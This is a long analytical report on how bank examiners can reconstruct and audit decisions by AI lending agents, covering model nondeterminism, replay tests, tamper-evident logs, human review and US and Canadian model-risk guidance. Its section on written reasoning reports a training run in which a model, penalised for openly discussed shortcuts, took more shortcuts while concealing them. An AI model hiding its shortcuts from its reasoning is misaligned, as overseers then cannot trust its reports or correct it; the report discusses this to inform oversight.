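An examiner may want to replay an agent's decision from the records on file. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness in a language model by setting its temperature to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely next word, but in practice its answers to the same prompt still vary.

One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

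The order changes because of batching. To save money, a supplier's server processes many customers' requests together, and the chip's software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the tiny differences spread through the model's layers until they change a word. The rest of the answer then builds on the changed text. The bank's memo therefore depends slightly on how many other customers were using the service at the time.

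Horace He and colleagues measured the effect in September 2025 for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They sent the same prompt, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and at the next token 992 continued one way and eight another. After the team replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

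This is more likely to change a loan decision when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives "refuse" a probability of 99% will almost certainly give the same answer again. If it gives "refuse" 50.1% and "approve" 49.9%, the number of other customers using the server could change the answer.

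A replay can also fail because the supplier has updated the model since the decision. An agent has more parts that can change than a single model does, including its instructions, its tools, the documents it searches and the software that interprets its replies.

### Tests on financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing client messages with a fixed disclaimer, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each model on each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs. Two outputs counted as consistent only if they matched exactly.

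At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were 100% consistent. On the filings task, two larger models were 75% and 56% consistent. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was only 12.5% consistent, or two runs in 16. Consistency also varied by task. At a temperature of 0.2, database queries stayed stable, while consistency on the filings questions fell to between 25% and 75%.

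Khatchadourian and Franco go too far when they conclude that small models suit regulated work better and class the largest as "non-compliant". They tested only one model of that size, and they work for IBM, which makes one of the two models that did best. He and colleagues had already made a model almost twice as large perfectly repeatable by changing the software that ran it. The regulators that Khatchadourian and Franco quote ask for consistent, traceable decisions and proper documentation, which a bank could provide even if two memos differed by a comma.

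Some of the variation came from the application around the model and was easy to remove. In earlier runs, setting the temperature to zero hadn't eliminated the variation, partly because the search software returned passages in a varying order. Sorting them by a fixed rule removed this source of variation.

Agents give an examiner more to compare. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on two sets of 50 invented cases. In one set, the agent decided what to do about a suspicious transaction. In the other, it dealt with faulty data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every run agreed, for five of the models:

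| Model | Transactions: same decision | Transactions: same tools in same order | Data: same decision | Data: same tools in same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini Flash | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

The first two models ran eight times on each case and the others three times, which makes the comparison unfair to the first two. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 43% for eight.

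When given a trade with a negative price, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the record in all three runs. But it also called a tool that refers the problem to a human in only one of them, a difference that an examiner who compared only decisions would miss. In three of the transaction cases, by contrast, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

The experiment's logs were faulty. They recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the program had never sent that setting. When the program couldn't find a decision in a model's reply, it filled in a default without marking it as one. For cases with changing decisions, it rewrote the logs and left the tools' results blank. If this can happen in a study of replay, a bank should probably try to reconstruct a few decisions from its own logs before an examiner does.

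### Restoring repeatability and what it costs

A supplier can make a model repeatable by forcing the chip to do its sums in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This is slower, because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each size. Thinking Machines' version took 61.5% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in repeatable mode.

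SGLang's repeatable mode also works at temperatures above zero. It calculates the "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same answer. A bank that stored the seed could therefore replay its model's answers while keeping some variety in the writing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed alone isn't enough, because it fixes the random choices but not the rounding. Fixing the arithmetic may not be enough either, because according to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations must also behave consistently.

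*LLM-42* proposes an approach that needs less computation. The server generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back wherever the two disagree. It does this only for requests that must be repeatable, so the extra computation is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). If those requests took a third longer and made up 5% of the total, the server would need less than 2% more capacity. That is a small increase for making loan decisions repeatable, but a bank that rents its model can't make the change itself. It has to persuade the supplier or run an open-weight model on its own servers.

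An agent's tool calls need separate treatment in a replay. If the replay calls the credit bureau again, the bureau will return new data. If it uses stored replies instead, the agent may make a call it didn't make the first time, which has no stored reply. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

The bank can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the language model less to decide. If the agent gathers documents and writes the memo while a conventional credit model makes the decision, the examiner can replay that decision exactly. The agent could still misread the applicant's income and pass the wrong figure to the credit model, but the examiner can check that figure against the payslip.

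Exact repeatability also doesn't show how close a decision was. It can confirm that the bank has kept the right inputs and model version, but a repeatable model will return the same refusal every time, even for an applicant it nearly approved. An examiner would learn more by running the stored case 100 times at the original settings with different seeds. If 97 runs end in refusal, the model refuses this applicant consistently, whereas 55 refusals would mean that it was almost as likely to approve the application.

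### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank can file this text with the decision. The text is weak evidence of why the model made that decision, because nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the reasons in it. For example, a model could refuse a loan partly because of the applicant's address, while its written reasoning mentions only her debts.

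Training can widen this gap. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated how much it had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

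A bank could make a similar mistake without training a model. Suppose its compliance staff notice that the agent's reasoning sometimes mentions applicants' ages, and they rewrite its instructions until this stops. The logs will look better, but age may still affect the decisions, and the bank will have lost its best warning of that.

If an agent's written reasoning mentions a forbidden factor, the examiner has good reason to investigate, but if it doesn't, the examiner has learned little. To test a stated reason, the examiner can change that one fact in the stored case and run both versions many times. If the agent refuses the application in 97 of 100 runs with high debt and 95 of 100 with low debt, debt was probably not the reason, even if the agent wrote that it was.

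The record of an agent's actions is better evidence than the agent's own account of them. If the agent writes in a memo that it reviewed six months of bank statements, but a complete log contains no request for them, the memo is wrong.

### Chained fingerprints

All of this evidence is worthless if the bank can quietly edit it. A bank can make edits detectable by chaining its log entries together with hashes, the short digital fingerprints that also identify a model's weights. It computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

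Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, entry n)

Here H is the hash function and Fₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. Changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. In this invented example, with fingerprints shortened to three characters, someone at the bank lowers the risk in entry 2 after the event:

| Entry | Original content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent retrieves lending policy, version 7 | 4c1 | 4c1 |
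| 2 | Credit model returns a risk of 22% | 9e0 | b27 |
| 3 | Agent drafts a refusal | 71d | 05a |
| 4 | Loan officer confirms the refusal | d38 | e96 |

The bank could still rewrite the whole chain, since anyone can compute a hash. It therefore has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its supervisor or a timestamping company. If the outsider holds d38 and the bank's log now ends in e96, someone has altered the log. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so even hourly deposits take almost no storage. However, the bank can still change entries made since the last deposit without detection.

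*Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes something similar for banks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each action by an agent would go into a shared ledger with a timestamp and an "inclusion proof", which shows that the entry is in the ledger. Usually, the bank combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one fingerprint remains. To prove that an entry is among a million others, it needs to reveal only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An examiner could then verify one applicant's record without seeing anyone else's.

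In Guda and colleagues' reference design, the log stores fingerprints of what each tool received and returned. Khatchadourian notes that an examiner can use these fingerprints to detect a change, but not to recover the original value. The bank therefore has to keep the text as well.

A chain also can't be used to detect events that were never logged. If an engineer gives the agent a second route to the credit bureau that bypasses the logging layer, every fingerprint will match even though the log is incomplete. Chaining doesn't make entries accurate either. If Khatchadourian's logs had been chained, they would still have contained the wrong temperature.

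The examiner needs records from outside the chain to find missing events. The language model supplier's invoices show how many requests it received, and the credit bureau has its own list of enquiries. If the bureau logged 10,400 enquiries in March and the agents logged 10,000, the bank has to explain the other 400.

The agents' decision records leave out people who drop out before the agents start. At the lender Guda and colleagues describe, roughly one applicant in nine couldn't use the automated process because it required both a working mobile number and a working e-mail address. An examiner who sampled only the decision records would probably never learn that these people existed.

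### Privacy and storage

A complete record of an agent's work puts payslips, bank statements and internal notes about a customer in one place, which makes it valuable to thieves. At roundtables in late 2025, financial firms named data protection laws as an obstacle to using AI more widely, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Some added that rules on where data may be stored could stop them from using the same system across borders.

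Guda and colleagues reduced the exposure by never sending raw documents to the language model. Separate software extracted the necessary fields and replaced personal details with codes, and the key to the codes stayed inside the lender's systems. This gives the examiner a short, tidy input to check, but the lender has to keep the original documents too because the extraction software can make mistakes. The model also had less information to work with, and unusual cases had to go to human reviewers.

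A bank may have to erase personal data once it no longer has a reason to keep them, even though the log cannot be changed. It can do this by storing the documents outside the chain and putting only their fingerprints in it. Deleting a document then leaves the chain intact. The bank should add a secret random number to each document before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could work out an applicant's income by computing the fingerprints of all plausible incomes and looking for a match.

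Storage is a smaller problem, though saving the same text repeatedly can make it larger. An agent typically sends the language model the whole history of the case at every step. If it takes 20 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes of text, saving every request in full takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes, while saving only the new text takes 100 kilobytes. For a million applications a year, that is about 1 terabyte with full requests, or 100 gigabytes with only the new text. Scanned documents would probably take up more space than either.

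### Human review as evidence

In the bank's process, a loan officer approves every draft, and banks often present such approval as the main safeguard. Several regulators doubted this in 2026. In a speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that relying on a human to check everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that it matters more for people to remain accountable for the whole process.

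Firms at the Bank's roundtables made a similar argument. Several wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. This would also save the firms money, so they have an interest in arguing for it. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work they have handed to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

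If a bank's agents draft 1,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes five minutes, the bank needs 83 hours of reviewing a day, or about 11 full-time staff. If it employs only three reviewers, each review will be much shorter, but the log will still show 1,000 approvals.

Those approvals are hard to interpret, because if officers accept 99% of the drafts, the agent may be excellent or the officers may not be reading them. The time officers spent and the documents they opened are better evidence that they reviewed a draft. Edits are better still, because an officer who corrects an income figure must have looked at it. Human reviewers don't necessarily keep good records either. Before Guda and colleagues introduced agents at their lender, reviewers worked across several systems and wrote unstructured notes, and nobody could reconstruct the reasons for some refusals.

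A bank could measure how well its officers catch errors by slipping drafts with known errors into their review queue and removing those drafts before they reach a customer. If officers catch 30 of 50, the bank can estimate that they catch about 60% of such errors, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way. That estimate would be much more useful to an examiner than even a very large number of recorded approvals. But the bank has to run the test while the officers are doing the work, because nobody can measure afterwards how carefully they were reading.

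## What US bank examiners ask for: model guidance from 2011 to 2026

A bank is more likely to test its loan officers, or to save everything its agent read, if it expects an examiner to ask about it. For 15 years, US banks learned what examiners would ask about their models mainly from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which is less demanding and leaves out AI agents.

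### The 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences when people base decisions on model outputs that are wrong, or misuse outputs that are right. The main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, don't depend on its success and have enough influence to get it changed. Validators had to check the design, keep monitoring the model and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

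Some details of the guidance were very useful for examining past decisions. Banks were to document their models so that "parties unfamiliar with a model", such as an examiner who arrives after the developer has left, could understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. Banks were also to log every change to a model's code so that auditors could check it, and to keep a list of their models that included recently retired ones.

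The guidance dealt with models rather than individual decisions. A bank could follow all of it and still be unable to produce the inputs for a particular rejected applicant or a working copy of the model version used to assess her.

The guidance didn't stop banks from making serious mistakes either. In January 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, and its traders went on to lose about $6.2 billion in the London Whale affair. The bank's own investigation found that the model ran on spreadsheets, which staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, so a rise from 2% to 3% counted as a 20% change instead of 40%.

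SR 11-7 was nine months old by then, and the bank's own reviewers had approved the model. The spreadsheets survived, so investigators could find the faulty formula a year later. The OCC's January 2013 order against the bank listed model development and implementation among the bank's failings.

### How the text changed

The new documentation standard is much weaker. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management", for example by helping a bank to keep operating and to track recommendations. The unfamiliar reader has disappeared, and with that reader the only practical test of whether a file was good enough. These are the changes that matter most to an examiner:

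| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and most fixed rules are outside |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| List of models | In use, under development or recently retired | In use or under development |
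| Validation | Generally by people with no stake in the result; a review of every model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model; the quality of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the bank |
| Changes to code | Log them all for auditors | No specific provision |
| Vendors' models | Require the vendor to supply evidence about design and test results | Develop an understanding of the model and monitor it; the vendor may not hand over code, data or methods |

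The third row could be decisive for the refused loan in the first section. The bank had retrained its model twice since the refusal, so it was no longer using the version that made the decision. A list that included retired models, with dates, might have identified that version. Under the new text, the bank can drop a version from its list on the day it replaces that version.

The new guidance keeps much of the old approach, including outcomes analysis and effective challenge, which still requires "sufficient independence". It is also more realistic about machine learning, because it lets validators rely on interpretability measures or comparisons with other models when they can't usefully review a model's theory. Banks often struggled to get evidence from vendors, so the new wording on purchased models describes what many of them could achieve.

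A small change to the definition of model risk may matter more than any of these. The definition now covers only adverse "financial" consequences, a limit that SR 11-7 did not have. A model that refuses reliable borrowers can badly harm them while costing the bank almost nothing.

### The $30 billion line and the excluded agents

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say it generally excludes smaller ones. The bank that refused the loan has $4 billion, so the guidance would cover it only if it had significant exposure to model risk, either because it used many complex models or because its business went beyond traditional community banking. An online lender that approves loans across the country by algorithm might be covered for both reasons, while a local bank that bought one credit model probably wouldn't be covered.

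The second exclusion applies to banks of every size. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should instead rely on its own risk management and governance to decide what controls these systems need.

The guidance probably covers the credit model that the lending agent in the previous section calls for a score. It does not cover the agent itself, which fetches the applicant's documents, passes her income to the model and drafts the refusal. If the bank's software refuses everyone whose risk is above 18%, that cut-off may also be outside the guidance, because it is a fixed rule. A validator could find no fault with the credit model even if the agent had misread the payslip and given it the wrong income.

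Commentators in the banking press warned banks not to treat this as permission to do nothing. In American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* advised them to build controls "around the risk, not the footnote", and *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asked whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Examiners could usefully ask the same question, because it takes a minute to ask and a vague answer is informative.

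In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew some of its instructions for examiners, namely the model risk booklet in their handbook and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies often use such requests to collect evidence before they write new guidance or rules, so the footnote may be temporary.

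### What an examiner may still criticise

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is less of a change than it appears, because SR 11-7 was never law and the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. In practice, though, banks had generally treated SR 11-7 almost as a requirement, and the new sentence makes it harder for examiners to treat the guidance that way.

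The agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But the OCC and FDIC have also narrowed what counts as unsafe or unsound. The version of their rule that they proposed in October 2025 would cover a practice that departs from prudent standards and has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The proposal set a related financial test for "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that a bank must address, though examiners could also issue these for actual violations of banking law.

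The agencies have since completed the rule. Comptroller Jonathan Gould described it as one of several steps to secure the OCC's return to "risk-based supervision", in which financial risks come before concerns about documentation (OCC announcement, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*).

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's lending agent keeps no record of the documents it read. SR 26-2 doesn't apply, because the system is an agent. The missing record probably won't cause material financial harm, so it wouldn't meet the test in the proposed rule. That leaves Regulation B, which requires the bank to give real reasons and keep applications. If the bank can't support the reasons on its notice, the examiner may be able to cite a violation. If the notice looks plausible and the application is on file, the examiner can suggest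 better logging, but the bank can decline.

The same rule would have been harder to apply in the JPMorgan case. An examiner who found the faulty formula in January 2012, before the large losses, would have had to argue that it was likely to materially harm a bank that earned a record profit of about $21 billion that year. The eventual loss of $6.2 billion might have counted as material harm. But at the time the examiner would have had only a careless spreadsheet and a number that had fallen suspiciously fast as evidence, and the bank's lawyers could have called both documentation problems.

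### The states' playbook and the OCC's framework

State supervisors began to fill the gap in September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of the largest banks are national banks, which the OCC supervises, but the playbook could be used at thousands of smaller banks that SR 26-2 generally leaves out.

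The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order that autumn, uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes even simple chatbots. Because SR 26-2 still covers conventional models, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The OCC also discloses that it used SI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed and approved it.

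The framework has even weaker legal status than ordinary guidance. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But it gives insight into what examiners may consider, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so banks will surely read it.

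The OCC divides the subject into 16 components, and nearly everything in them is optional. A bank "may" document what an agent is designed to do, which data and systems it can reach and when a human must step in, and "may" do so again after a material change. Its data governance "may" cover the system's prompts, outputs and logs as well as its input data. These records would be excellent to have for a lending agent, but the framework adds no duty to keep them.

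The OCC's most useful suggestion in the framework is that a bank could set a system's risk tier by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how well it can explain the result.

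The lending agent could be deployed in two ways. In the first, it drafts a memo and a loan officer decides. In the second, it sends refusals directly to applicants and refers only approvals to an officer. The language model, tools and data are identical, but the second version belongs in a higher tier because nobody looks at a refusal before it reaches the applicant. Refusals pose little risk to the bank's balance sheet, since the bank lends no money and can reverse the decision if the applicant complains. They can still harm the applicant, who may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by then, or may never learn that she had grounds to complain.

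The first agent could belong in the higher tier too. If officers accept 99% of its drafts after a few seconds each, the bank has given it more authority than the bank's procedures suggest. The framework defines a "human in the loop" as a person who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and a "human on the loop" as a person who monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. Officers who approve every draft without reading it do not meet either definition.

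Assigning a model too low a tier is therefore an obvious way for a bank to do less than it should, and the OCC has already found large banks that classed AI models as low risk. An examiner who accepts the bank's tier may never review the logs.

### The evidence an examiner could request

The OCC groups testing, documentation and auditability, suppliers, and internal audit under "assurance", which concerns evidence that the bank's controls keep working. According to Morrison Foerster, the rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. An automated loan refusal would be fairly material by most of the factors above.

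The OCC prescribes no set of documents. An examiner who wanted to apply the framework to the lending agent could reasonably ask for these:

| Component | What to request | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | The agent's approved task, tools and permissions on the date of the refusal | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Risk classification | The memo that set the agent's tier, and later revisions | Whether the bank treated the agent as a drafting aid or as a decision-maker |
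| Human review | Cases per officer, time spent on each, and results of tests with planted errors | Whether officers could catch a bad refusal |
| Data governance | The schedule for deleting prompts, retrieved documents and outputs | Whether the evidence should still exist |
| Suppliers | The contract, and every notice of a model change | Which language model answered, and what the bank may demand from its maker |
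| Performance monitoring | Refusal rates and alerts for the surrounding weeks | Whether the agent was behaving unusually |
| Testing | The test cases, the failures and the version tested | Whether the bank had tested the version that handled this case |
| Documentation and auditability | Complete records of 15 refusals that the examiner picks at random | Whether the bank can trace a refusal from start to finish |
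| Internal audit | The auditors' report, their working papers and any problems still open | Whether anyone outside the lending team had tried to reconstruct a decision |

Random selection is important because a bank that chooses its own examples will naturally choose complete ones. If a fifth of all records are incomplete, the chance that 15 random files are all complete is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. If only one record in 20 is incomplete, the chance is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A sample of 15 files will therefore probably reveal a widespread gap but could easily miss a rare one.

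The examiner could also ask to watch the bank's staff reconstruct one refusal. This would test auditability better than any policy document, because it would show whether the staff can find the right prompt, model version and documents. It would probably also reveal problems such as logs that only one engineer knows how to search.

US law entitles the examiner to see any of these records that exist. But if the bank has never run planted-error tests or kept the retrieved documents, the framework does not require it to start.

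### Canada's firmer guideline

Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers every federally regulated bank and insurer, with no size threshold like the American $30 billion, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods. It also expects institutions to track recently decommissioned models, an expectation the American agencies dropped around the same time.

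E-23 is still a set of principles and, like SR 11-7, is guidance rather than legislation. OSFI expects a firm to match its controls to each model's risk and to its own size, so a small lender needn't copy a large bank. The main difference is that OSFI says what it expects and can hold a firm to it, while the OCC describes what a bank might consider. A Canadian examiner who asks which version of an AI model was running 18 months earlier will be able to cite a published expectation.

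IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit in May 2026, and the Financial Stability Board published work on sound practices in June. Neither international body has legal power over banks or brokers, so their advice applies to firms only if national supervisors adopt it.

### Flexible principles or firm duties

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a shift to more flexible principles. There are good arguments for that shift, though it is often dismissed as deregulation.

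Uniform duties put the heaviest burden on the banks that benefit least from them. A small bank that buys a widely used credit model would learn little from paying a consultant to validate it every year. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance didn't require annual validation, presumably because some believed it did.

Detailed rules on new technology can also require the wrong thing. If the agencies had written a rule for AI in 2020, they might have required a bank to reproduce every output exactly. That requirement works for credit models, but it could have pushed banks towards small, repeatable language models with worse judgement. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which is much easier with guidance than with a regulation.

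The third argument concerns what examiners focus on. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Many concerned governance and process, but the bank collapsed because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors fled. Supporters of the new approach conclude that examiners had spent years on paperwork while a more serious, visible danger grew.

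The same review also contains good evidence for the opposite view. In 2022, the bank's model showed that a rise in interest rates would reduce the economic value of its equity (the value of its assets minus its deposits and other debts) by more than the bank's own limit allowed. The bank then changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. It had little evidence for the change, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. An examiner who asked for the record of that change and the reasons for it would have been asking about both documentation and the bank's most dangerous financial risk.

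Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's framework leaves each bank to decide how AI affects fair lending. It wants a mandatory explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and mandatory independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, who works on AI for the group, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal.

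The first demand partly describes existing law, because lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the OCC's framework doesn't change that. The demand for independent audits would add more, because someone has to check that the reasons are correct. The allegations about Earnest's drop-down menu illustrate how a lender can send every applicant a reason and still send the wrong one.

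Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, complained that the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The second complaint has some basis. The OCC tells examiners that banks needn't define a separate "risk appetite" for SI, meaning a statement of how much of that risk they will accept. But according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the governance component says the board and senior management may establish one. The first complaint is harder to assess, because the same component says the board "may" name accountable executives but doesn't require it to.

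In October 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on examiners issuing and escalating criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks from AI. In May, the OCC had found that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyberattacks on banks, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

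Warren's argument is persuasive for cyber security, where a weakness may cause no losses for years and then very large ones in a single night. An examiner who must first show likely financial harm could easily act too late. Supporters of the limits can reply that a serious security weakness is a material financial risk, so examiners can still criticise it. How well this works depends largely on how willing examiners are to do so when the bank disputes their forecast.

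The argument for firm duties is even stronger for record-keeping. A bank can strengthen a weak password policy after an examiner complains, but it can't go back and record what an agent read last March. If examiners may object to missing logs only once they see material harm, it will be too late to create the logs that could have explained it. The industry's objections are also weaker here, because a duty to keep the inputs, version and output of each credit decision would cost little and wouldn't favour any particular technology.

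### Examiners' skills and numbers

Some people think that examiners mostly need to use the powers they already have. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have some tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely, although federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. Harker is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

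Using the tools takes trained people, who Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn are scarce. In *AI risk management guides for community banks*, published in Independent Banker, the magazine of a trade group for small banks, an interviewee says that people in supervision "are still learning" about AI and recommends a shared glossary of AI terms to examiners as well as bankers. This is only one remark from the industry, but it suggests that basic vocabulary is still a problem, particularly when the OCC has just renamed the whole subject.

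The evidence on staff numbers is better. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve reported that banking-sector assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, while its supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Assets per member of supervisory staff therefore rose by about 41%. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most Federal Reserve examiners work at the regional Reserve Banks, so the plan doesn't mean 30% fewer inspections, but the division sets policy for those examiners.

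The OCC suggests that AI could make bank supervision more efficient. An examiner could use a language model to search a million decision records for missing fields or for reasons that don't match the inputs. This would be a sensible use, since a person can check each problem it finds against the original file. It would also make good records more valuable, because software can search consistent log entries at that scale but can do little with a folder of memos or a drop-down menu that nobody saved.

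Examiners need more skill to apply flexible principles than fixed rules. If a rule requires banks to store the model version, an examiner only has to check that the version is there. Under the OCC's framework, the examiner has to judge whether a bank's logging is proportionate to an agent's autonomy and the consequences of its actions. The examiner then has to persuade the bank, which is free to disagree and, if it is large, may send a dozen specialists to the meeting.
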